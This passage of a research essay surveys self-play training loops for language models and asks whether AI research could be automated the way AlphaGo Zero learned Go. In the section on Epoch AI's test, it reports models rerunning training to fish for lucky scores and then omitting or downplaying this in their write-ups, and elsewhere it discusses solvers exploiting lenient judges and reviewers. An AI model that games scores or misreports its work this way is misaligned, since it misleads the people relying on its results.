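R-Zero's questions became harder between the first and third rounds. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, by GPT-4o's judgement, but only 47% of the third round's. Ambiguous questions are a bigger danger for R-Zero than easy ones, because they split the vote just as difficult questions do and so can earn the Challenger a high reward. Requiring at least three answers to agree removes some of these questions. Without the agreement filter, the maths score dropped from 49.1 to 47.4 and the general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7.

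Exercises become too easy when the proposer stops improving. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this on a training loop for open-ended tasks, such as writing and research, by training the proposer only in the first round while the solver kept learning. By the third round, the solver's average score on its practice tasks had risen from 0.53 to 0.71, well above the target of 0.5. Its score on outside tests rose by only 0.8 points after the first round, compared with 3.4 when both kept learning.

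This seems to conflict with Absolute Zero, where performance fell only slightly when the proposer got no training of its own. But a single model played both roles there, so the proposer still changed as the solver learned. In SCOPE's test, the proposer was a separate model that stayed the same.

### Does the model learn its own mistakes?

R-Zero works because a vote among ten of the Solver's answers, which it uses to label each question, is usually more accurate than a single answer. In GPT-4o's check, the labels beat the best Solver's own accuracy by 18 points on the first round's questions, 15.5 on the second's and 12.5 on the third's, so the Solver had less to gain from the later labels. When most of the Solver's answers share a mistake, the vote labels that mistake as correct, and training then makes it more common.

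Using one model to both write and answer the questions made the labels worse from the start, and the maths score began to fall after one round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

But wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. In the second round, models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters had labels of similar accuracy, 53% and 56%, yet the smaller one got worse while the larger one still improved slightly. Huang and colleagues think the models may also have lost variety by training only on their own output. The maths score dropped to 45.8 without the penalty for repetitive questions, which fits this idea, but they did not measure variety directly.

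### Does the loop run out of things to learn?

A closed loop can teach a model something new, even though everything the loop produces comes from the model's own weights. The rules of Go already determine what perfect play is, so AlphaGo Zero's games contained nothing that the rules didn't imply. It still improved, because working out what the rules imply takes an enormous amount of computation, and training stored some of the results in its network.

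Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, therefore ask how much a learner of limited size and computing power can get from its data. They separate structure that the learner can pick up and reuse from whatever still looks random to it. They estimate the amount of learnable structure, called epiplexity, as

S ≈ Σ [log 1/P(i)(z(i)) − log 1/P(M)(z(i))], summed over all tokens z(i)

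P(i) is the probability the model gave to a token just before training on it, and P(M) is the probability it gives after all the training. The logarithm of 1/P measures how surprising the token is, so S adds up how much surprise the training removed. These invented figures, in bits per token, show how it works:

| Training data | Surprise before | Surprise after | Learnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One easy puzzle, over and over | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
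| Random digits | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Puzzles with a pattern the model can find | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A pattern too complicated for the model would look like random digits. Exercises therefore have to get richer as the solver improves, while staying simple enough for it to learn from.

A model can set itself problems like this because some questions are easier to write than to answer. For example, it can multiply two large primes and then ask for the factors. The multiplication is quick and the model already knows the answer, but finding the factors from the product may take a lot of work.

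Liu, Qi and colleagues measured epiplexity, or how much there is to learn, in the three kinds of coding puzzle that Absolute Zero uses. Stronger proposers wrote puzzles with more to learn. Puzzles in which the solver must write a program had much more to learn than those in which it must find an input or an output. This is consistent with the three points Absolute Zero lost without the program-writing puzzles. For the same set of puzzles, the amount to learn rose with solver size but fell for the largest solvers, probably because they could memorise the puzzles.

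When they let the self-play continue, the amount of learnable structure fluctuated instead of growing, the solver got worse, and the proposer fell back on a few kinds of problem. Their theory predicts this, but the result doesn't show that the lack of learnable structure caused the decline. Something else, such as unstable training, could have caused both. The measure is also new, and Liu, Qi and colleagues concede that a model may learn structure that doesn't help with the tasks people care about.

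### Does the filter matter more than the reward?

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem lies in the filter that decides which exercises enter training, and that other researchers have focused too much on the reward. In the paper's experiments, a proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and a solver predicts the output. The filter, like Absolute Zero's, admits a program only if it works and gives the same output twice.

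They changed the filter and the rewards separately. The solver earned its reward either for matching the real output or for agreeing with its other 15 attempts. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, judged either by the real output or by what the proposer claimed the output was. They repeated the tests in a tiny invented language with 15 operations, where every valid program gives exactly one whole number:

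| Filter | Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Correct answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Correct answers | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Its own claim | Correct answers | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
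| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the tiny language. Every version learned with the filter on, even when the solver received no feedback on whether its answers were correct. In Python, every version collapsed when the filter was off.

Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement among its attempts soon learns to give the same answer every time, whatever the program does. Within about 200 steps, its attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost never correct. Unclear programs make this worse because they have no correct answer for the attempts to agree on instead. A solver rewarded for correct answers failed because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output varies from run to run, such as ones that print a set in no fixed order. Matching the real output was then no longer a reliable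 test of correctness. In the tiny language, which has no such programs, the solver's performance stayed close to its starting level.

With the filter off and a solver rewarded for agreement, the collapse in Python was faster when the proposer was judged by real outputs than when it was judged by its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the "grounded proposer paradox", since one would expect a proposer judged by real outputs to do less damage. They explain that such a proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to settle on one answer. The paradox concerns only the speed of the collapse, since both versions ended near zero. In the tiny language, the solver finished with a higher score when its proposer was judged by real outputs, 38% against 18%, so the effect may not be general.

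The filter also has to be strict. When it let in 5% of the programs that should have failed, accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%, but on the training problems, the gap between how often the solver agreed with itself and how often it was right grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 65.1% when the filter let in 20% of those programs, but only 0.4% when it let in 40%. Even then, the score on a broader set of tests, which included other kinds of problem, was slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the collapse.

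These experiments are strong evidence that bad exercises cause collapse, but a good filter did not prevent a plateau. With the strictest filter, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440 as it reused old problems, and then stopped improving. By the end, less than 1% of what the proposer wrote was suitable for training, and most of the rest was at the wrong level of difficulty.

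Pu and colleagues' filter is also a verifier, but it checks the exercise instead of the answer. They could build it because Python can run any program. R-Zero has no equivalent check for mathematics questions written in ordinary language, so it filters by agreement, which is what becomes unreliable.

### Bringing in material from outside

The most direct remedy is to give the proposer documents to draw on. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model in two roles. The Challenger writes a question about a document from a large collection, and the Reasoner answers it without seeing the document. Using documents lets the Challenger set questions that the model couldn't answer from memory, and the documents supply the correct answers. *SPICE* reports gains of 8.9% in mathematics and 9.8% in general reasoning.

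Documents supply new facts and varied topics, but Liu, Qi and colleagues doubt that a fixed collection is enough, because the system eventually adapts to it. They suggest having the proposer search for documents on topics the solver keeps getting wrong. This requires a model to identify gaps in its own knowledge, which they describe as a hard problem in itself.

A small amount of human data can also help. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) changes R-Zero by showing the Challenger a few human-written examples. The Solver then trains on questions of medium difficulty, some written by people and some by the Challenger. When Huang and colleagues mixed human-labelled problems into R-Zero's own, the average maths score was 51.0, compared with 50.6 for the human problems alone and 49.9 for R-Zero's alone. Using R-Zero first and human problems afterwards worked better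 still.

Human examples probably help partly by adding variety. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds of request they contained. Without examples, the most varied model scored 12.0. Prompting with all 175 requests from a human-written set raised the score to 29.1. The human requests themselves scored 20.0.

Larger models seem only to delay the problem. R-Zero's smallest model peaked after one round and its 4-billion-parameter model after three, but both then declined. Liu, Qi and colleagues recommend letting a model grow, or think for longer, as its exercises become harder. Otherwise it may fail an exercise only because it ran out of room to reason. They did not test this remedy, and their measurements suggest a larger solver may memorise more instead of learning more.

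### When no program can check the answer

Most requests to language models have no single right answer. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) treats such tasks as a game. One model plays both a Challenger, which writes requests to minimize the reward, and a Solver, which tries to maximize it. According to a reader's notes (*2025 Language Self Play for Data Free Training*, 2025), the purely competitive version needed an extra reward for quality to keep training stable. This makes sense, since the easiest way to make a Solver fail is to ask for something impossible or meaningless. Self-play improved a 3-billion-parameter model's instruction following and sometimes beat training on existing data.

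Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a score for the answer altogether. Their proposer writes a question q and a hint h. A second model, the generator, answers the question without the hint, and the proposer's reward depends on how much less likely that answer becomes once the generator has seen the hint:

δ = (1/T) · Σ [log P(a(t) | q) − log P(a(t) | q, h)], summed over the T tokens of the answer

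Each token's probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the answer. If the question is easy or the hint is useless, the hint changes little and δ is close to zero. The generator then writes a new answer with the hint and learns to prefer it to the old one. Training uses only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because a very high δ may mean that the hint gave away the answer.

After two rounds, G-Zero had raised the average score of one 8-billion-parameter model from 34.0 to 35.4 and of another from 42.8 to 43.9. R-Zero lowered both averages. It made both models worse at conversation and following instructions, and improved only the first model's mathematics. But G-Zero's gains are small, and its second round brought no further gain in mathematics. δ also doesn't measure whether a hint is correct. For a question about the capital of Australia, a hint that the capital is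 the largest city makes "Canberra" less likely and raises δ. G-Zero's developers prove that their method works under certain assumptions, including that such errors are rare.

SCOPE comes closer to an outside check. Its Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task that requires research. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same article and writes a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. The Solver sees only the task and has to search for information. The frozen copy then marks each point as met or not, and the Solver's score is the share it met. These are the average scores on eight sets of open-ended tests:

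| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | About 9,000 collected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

SCOPE did about as well as training on the collected prompts. All three models still improved in the third round, but by less than before, and Kwan and colleagues stopped there.

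The loop also depended on safeguards. Judges of this kind tend to favour long answers, so SCOPE reduces the reward for answers over a certain length. Qwen3-8B's score fell to 32.8 in the third round without this penalty, and to 37.4 without checks that each task was about its article. Both versions had scored about as well as the full system for two rounds, so these drops would not have appeared in a shorter experiment.

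The rubric seems to make self-marking workable. Using a smaller model to write rubrics lowered the average by 2.8 points because it left out specific facts, such as dates and names, but the size of the marking model hardly mattered. Yu and colleagues also found that rubrics helped when they tested nine models on 150 examples designed to mislead judges with length, formatting or a confident tone. The models picked the better answer 36% to 54% of the time without a rubric and 64% to 84% with one. Even with a rubric, the best judge was wrong about one time in six, and a solver that trains against such a judge for long enough may learn to exploit those errors.

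*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a single hard programming problem without any way to check its solutions to that problem. A proposer reads the problem and writes simpler, related ones. For example, if the original problem involves the greatest common divisor of groups of numbers, a practice problem might ask for the largest number that divides at least K of them. The proposer also writes a program for each practice problem, and Python runs it to produce the correct outputs, so solutions to the practice problems can be checked.

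Training on self-set exercises raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points on problems that the original model solved up to 70% of the time. Most of the gain came within ten training steps, after which the score levelled off. The method did more than reinforce the model's most common answer, since it beat majority voting when the correct solution was only the second most common. The exercises made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but they made almost no difference on problems that the original model solved less than 10% of the time.

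### Why Go didn't stall like this

AlphaGo Zero also learned from its own output for millions of games, and its tree search played a role similar to R-Zero's voting. However, the rules of Go determined the winner of every game, regardless of the network's predictions. If the network wrongly evaluated a group of stones as safe, it could lose the group and the game, and training would correct the error. In R-Zero, if most of the Solver's answers share a mistake, that mistake wins the vote and training reinforces it.

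Self-play in Go needs no proposer, because a player that gets stronger is automatically a harder opponent for its copy. Writing good exercises is a different skill from solving them, and a proposer has to learn it from little more than the solver's success rate. Doing well in a game between two language models also isn't guaranteed to lead to anything useful. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* points out that the theoretical case for self-play applies to competitive games, while most language tasks are at least partly cooperative.

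In self-play, a Go network learns to correct a mistake only if its opponent punishes it, so KataGo could become superhuman and still lose to ring attacks. This weakness didn't spoil the rest of its training, because every game still ended with a correct result and the network could keep learning from the mistakes its copies did punish.

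## Does AI research have the properties of a board game?

To learn AI research by practice, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, a system would have to repeatedly think of a change to how models learn, test it in an experiment, and adjust its own weights according to the result. How well this could work without human examples depends on which of the five board-game properties AI research has.

The answer depends on the task, because AI research consists of many different jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). These include monitoring a training run and deciding whether to run a larger trial of a new training recipe. The group warns that forecasters rely on whatever is easiest to measure, while much of the work has no clear criterion for success.

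### Training runs as a simulator

AI research has a better simulator than most sciences. A chemist's simulator imitates molecules and may get them wrong, but an AI researcher who wants to know whether a change helps a small language model can make the change, train the model and measure the result. The experiment is real, so a system learning from it can't pick up false habits from a faulty imitation.

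However, companies mostly want to know what helps large models, and they can afford few full-size training runs. Researchers therefore try out ideas on small models and hope the results carry over. They often describe a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, with a formula called a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

C is the amount of computation that goes into training, E is a floor that no amount of computation can get below, and A and α depend on the training method. Suppose that an old method has A = 1 and α = 0.10, a new one has A = 0.95 and α = 0.09, and C counts multiples of the smallest test. This table gives the part of the loss above the floor:

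| Computation | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

In the smallest test, the new method looks 5% better than the old one. Its advantage shrinks as computation increases and disappears at about 170 times the computation of the smallest test, after which the old method wins. A system that practised only on the smallest runs would therefore be rewarded every time for choosing the method that is worse at large scale.

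Testing each idea at several sizes guards against this, but it takes much more computing. OpenRSI, a research community that builds tests for AI research agents, has a task in which an agent designs a better optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The task covers six model sizes. Training the smallest, with 550 million parameters, takes 17.6 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Training the largest, with 2.5 billion parameters, takes 2,932 GPU-hours, 167 times as many, and even that model is small by current standards.

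AlphaGo Zero also used its simulator to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations before every move. If each simulation were a training run, a system doing AI research would need 1,600 experiments to choose its next one. It could instead learn to predict how experiments will turn out, as MuZero learned to predict the results of its moves. Experienced researchers do something similar when they reject an idea without testing it. But the system would first have to run many real experiments to make its predictions accurate.

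### Discoveries with a fixed score

Some goals in AI research are as easy to score as a game. The nanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes one of the biggest human contributions, an optimiser called Muon, which cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

AI systems now do well on problems like this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent examples, including agents that searched through nanoGPT training set-ups and beat the human baseline. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes another system, TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model while it works on a problem. TTT-Discover wrote a program for graphics processors that was over 15% better than the best human versions. The engineers who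 set the task thought its strategy was much like that of the best people, "but executed better".

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies this approach to many kinds of program. A language model suggests changes to a program, a computer scores each new version, and the model then works from the best versions. In one case, AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. As in this case, a fixed score often covers only a small part of a much larger system.

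The closest parallel to AlphaGo Zero is a learning algorithm that a machine discovered. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues trained many agents on 57 Atari games. A separate network, instead of a rule written by a person, determined how the agents updated their policies and predictions. The researchers trained that network to produce a rule that earned agents more reward. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on the Atari games, and beat several leading algorithms on tests not used to discover it.

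This is strong evidence that a machine can learn a piece of AI research from results alone. But this piece had an exact score, because the games provided one automatically. People also chose the games, designed the method for finding the learning rule, and decided that a better rule was worth looking for.

Scores of this kind also let researchers measure how much a new model speeds up research. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI capabilities, gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR calls the study a pilot, and because people took part in the work, the result doesn't show what Fable 5 could do alone.

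### What one number misses

The most obvious single score for AI research is how well a model predicts text. Researchers usually express it as perplexity:

perplexity = e^L, where L = −(1/N) · Σ log P(t(i)), summed over N tokens

P(t(i)) is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If L is 2, the perplexity is about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A computer can calculate perplexity exactly for any text, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using it to help set limits on how fast AI advances.

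In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls perplexity an excellent research tool but objects to relying on it in this way. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, so it misses everything the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at code and science. Kaplan also warns that a limit based on perplexity would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

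OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Open-weight models show a similar pattern. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that models with equal perplexity still gained capability about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75% as fast) as the best open models did over the same period. Ivanov isn't sure that the result holds for the leading companies' private models.

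A system that practised research with perplexity as its only reward would therefore get no reward for discovering better reinforcement learning, even though this has been a major source of progress. Adding more tests to the score would help, but someone would have to choose them, and the system could learn to do well on those particular tests. Researchers also care whether a result is new, important, and correctly explained, and no program can reliably check that. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for science policy.

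### Epoch AI's test: inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a training method when the goal has a score. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to each develop a new method of training a language model after pretraining. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

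Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After correcting for the slowdown and leaving out gains that came from breaking the spirit of the task, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

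Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

This trick works because training runs involve luck. If a method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point between identical runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even though the method hasn't changed. Luck affects single games of Go too, but AlphaGo Zero could play 400 games to test whether a new network was really stronger. Few researchers can repeat an experiment 400 times, so a system that learned from its best scores could easily learn to rerun experiments until it got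 a lucky score instead of finding better methods.

Owen and Bye also report on newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short, even when it could read the paper. None of the models matched the original result, so they seem to have difficulty implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

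The test is limited to one invention, SDPO, which succeeded, while plenty of human projects with similar budgets presumably fail. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have lowered its score. The newer results also measure knowledge of SDPO as much as ability to invent, so they are weak evidence of how much models have improved at invention.

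### Kirgis and colleagues: answering a research question

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without a fixed score. They gave the agents the main questions from two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results as if reviewing for a conference. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables differs from the expected input.

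Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for graphics processors, and full web access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first paper scored 2 and the second scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The researchers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to the researchers' own early approaches.

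The agents then gave up on those ideas too soon. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried six approaches in 14 hours, usually with small or artificial datasets, and decided to write a paper arguing that nothing worked. One of the graders, David Africa, observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use.

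Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or faked results to make their papers look better. This differs from what Epoch AI saw, perhaps because the agents had no numerical score to raise. The agents were told to improve their papers using reviews from other AI systems, and they mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims.

Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced many of the same problems. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The researchers disclose that some leaders of the study were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the reviews and many of the records, so others can check at least part of their judgement.

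These tests measured what the models could do at the time, without practice on many similar projects. AlphaGo Zero also played like a beginner after three hours of training, so the models might still improve with practice. But their poor results show that they can't yet replace the human judgement needed to score that practice.

### Where the difficulty would come from

AI research has no opponent that improves along with the learner. A research system could compete with a copy of itself to get the lower loss, but both would still need a problem to work on, and neither copy's efforts would make that problem harder.

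A record can partly replace an opponent. In the nanoGPT speedrun, each new best time becomes the one to beat, much as Samuel's Beta copied Alpha's weights after losing to it. OpenRSI likewise scores agents against the human recipe they start from. But a record doesn't stay at the learner's level. As researchers use up the easy improvements, a system of fixed ability will succeed less and less often, and would then need new problems.

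If the system set its own research questions, it could drift into pointless ones, as some provers did when they wrote their own conjectures. For example, it could keep testing the same optimiser with slightly different settings. The guides that steered provers away from pointless conjectures relied on target problems from people, and AI research has fewer agreed targets than competition mathematics.

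The opponent could also be a reviewer that looks for flaws in the researcher's papers. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, a copy of the agent reviewed each draft without seeing the earlier work and never accepted one. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, which suggests that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, the reviews could serve as a reward for training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Adding some good papers would be a simple way to test whether the reviewer can distinguish them from bad ones.

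The agents also had access to a more lenient reviewing tool, which recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. If training rewarded them for good reviews, they would have an even stronger reason to write for the most lenient reviewer. Unlike a win in Go, a good review can be earned by persuasion, even when the paper is wrong.

### Getting a first success

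Beginners at Go learn from random games because one side always wins. Research with a fixed score is similar because every training run that finishes gets a score, and a small change usually makes the result slightly better or worse. Even a weak researcher could learn from these differences if they are large enough to distinguish from luck.

Current models are also far from random. METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, before models fail at it more than half the time. This length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 2026, according to *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

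Models can already run some known procedures with little help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a short prompt to find suitable settings, choose graphics processors and run the training script for a smaller model. This saves researchers' time, but models can learn much more easily from running a script than from deciding which new method to try, because a script plainly works or fails.

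Open-ended research gives far fewer successes. If a system writes an acceptable paper once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain no success 99.2% of the time, so training has no better attempt to compare with the rest. Partial credit would help, as checkpoints helped Explorer-Zero with household tasks. For instance, a reviewer could reward a sound experiment in an otherwise poor paper. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test produced some minor findings that interested the authors, so there was something to reward. But someone has to decide which partial results deserve credit, and a learner can collect credit for sound but pointless experiments.

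Such a system would start from a model pretrained on thousands of human papers. In this respect, AI research is much closer to StarCraft and formal mathematics than to Go, because AlphaStar and AlphaProof both learned from human examples before they improved through practice.

### The cost of practice

Even with a perfect scoring method, an AI research system would need enough experiments to learn from. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day training run. Suppose a research system needed as many experiments. If each took one hour on one accelerator (a chip for training neural networks), they would take 4.9 million accelerator-hours, or about 560 years on a single accelerator. If each used eight accelerators for a day, they would take about 940 million accelerator-hours.

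This table adds two of OpenRSI's training runs, and shows how long each total would take a company with 100,000 accelerators that did nothing else:

| One experiment | Total for 4.9 million | Time on 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator for an hour | 4.9 million hours | 2 days |
| OpenRSI's smallest run (17.6 hours) | 86 million hours | 5 weeks |
| Eight accelerators for a day | 940 million hours | 13 months |
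| OpenRSI's largest run (2,932 hours) | 14.4 billion hours | 16 years |

A very large company therefore has enough computation for tiny experiments, but not for experiments on even a 2.5-billion-parameter model. These estimates treat all accelerators as equal and assume the company can keep all of them in use. Outsiders rarely know how much computation a company could spare, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes information on how Anthropic allocates its own.

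They also leave out the cost of the model that does the research. At the $3,000 per paper that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, 4.9 million papers would cost about $15 billion, excluding experiments.

More accelerators can't remove all of the waiting. AlphaGo Zero played about 200 batches of 25,000 games over three days, and later batches depended on what the network had learned from earlier ones. If a research system needed as many batches of day-long experiments, practice would take at least 200 days. With six-day projects like those in Kirgis and colleagues' test, it would take more than three years.

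The least certain assumption is the number of experiments, because we can't infer from Go how many a research system would need. If 1,000 day-long experiments were enough, they would take 192,000 accelerator-hours, which 1,000 accelerators could supply in eight days. The computation needed to train Go programs also fell sharply, and KataGo needed only a fiftieth as much as similar programs. The same reduction here would cut 940 million accelerator-hours to about 19 million, or roughly eight days for the company with 100,000 accelerators.

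A research system might learn from far fewer experiments than AlphaGo Zero needed games, because each experiment can teach it more. A win or a loss provides at most one bit of information, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that a single token of text can provide up to about 16 bits in pretraining. An experiment also produces error messages, measurements at every stage of training, and examples of what the model got wrong. A person can often use these to work out why an idea failed, but training on the final score alone would ignore them.

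Language models have recently become better at this kind of learning. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which leading models could keep notes on a complicated board game but didn't improve even after 30 attempts. Ou's more recent *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. A board game gives much clearer feedback than a research project, so the same models might improve more slowly at research. Researchers could test this directly by giving the models ten related research problems and comparing their work on the first and last.

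## What does the precedent say about the speed of an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion would be a period of accelerating progress in which AI systems do AI research and build better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Nobody has seen one, so people look for precedents. AlphaGo Zero is a popular choice because it went from random moves to superhuman Go in a few days.

However, people designed its learning method, which stayed the same throughout training. The precedent can therefore show how quickly a system may gain ability once someone has found a good method, but not how quickly AI systems would find better ones.

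### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about "foom", a sudden jump in which one AI system far surpasses the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that a better design for learning could matter more than any amount of accumulated knowledge. Hanson expected progress to be slower and more widely shared, because he thought AI would need a lot of knowledge about each field and specialised parts from many companies.

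In MIRI's 2017 *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. He notes that the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. It was also simpler than its predecessors, so one laboratory could build it without a market of suppliers. And in about two years, without any self-improvement, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky admits he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

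Some of these points are weaker than they look. Yudkowsky mentions that AlphaGo Zero used only four TPUs, but it used those to play matches, and training took far more hardware. The program also got much of its strength from a type of network that researchers elsewhere had developed for recognising images, which is a little closer to Hanson's picture, although it was only one borrowed part. DeepMind's lead in Go didn't last long, since by 2019 KataGo could learn the game with far less hardware.

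Hanson replied that what matters is how fast one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Programmers already had many simple, general tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software combines such tools in complicated ways, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity. One impressive program built mainly on one simple tool is therefore weak evidence of what a broad system would need.

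Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system but pointed out that people still took centuries to learn to play it well. He thought Hanson's side would now have to assume that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast learner couldn't learn quickly.

Large language models have since provided some evidence for both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views. Silver and Sutton note that a single model can write poetry, solve physics problems and diagnose medical issues, whereas Hanson's view would suggest that such breadth needs many specialised parts. His estimate that broad human-level AI might take centuries also now looks far too slow. But the models got their breadth from human text, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. An explosion of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind would need both a broad system and progress that no longer depends on human knowledge.

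### Do learning algorithms transfer better than networks?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses AlphaZero in a different argument in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). The paper is about a *software* intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software inside a data centre while hardware stays roughly constant.

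Forethought argues that a training algorithm can be useful for tasks that a network it trained can't do. This is its answer to sceptics who might say that AI systems trained only in a data centre would be useless at most work outside it. AlphaZero's chess network can't play Go, but the same algorithm can train another network that does. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was meant for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also learn string theory.

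So the AI researchers in the data centre would have to find an algorithm that learns a new task from about as much experience as a person needs. Copies of it could then learn jobs like nursing and accounting, which the researchers wouldn't have to master themselves.

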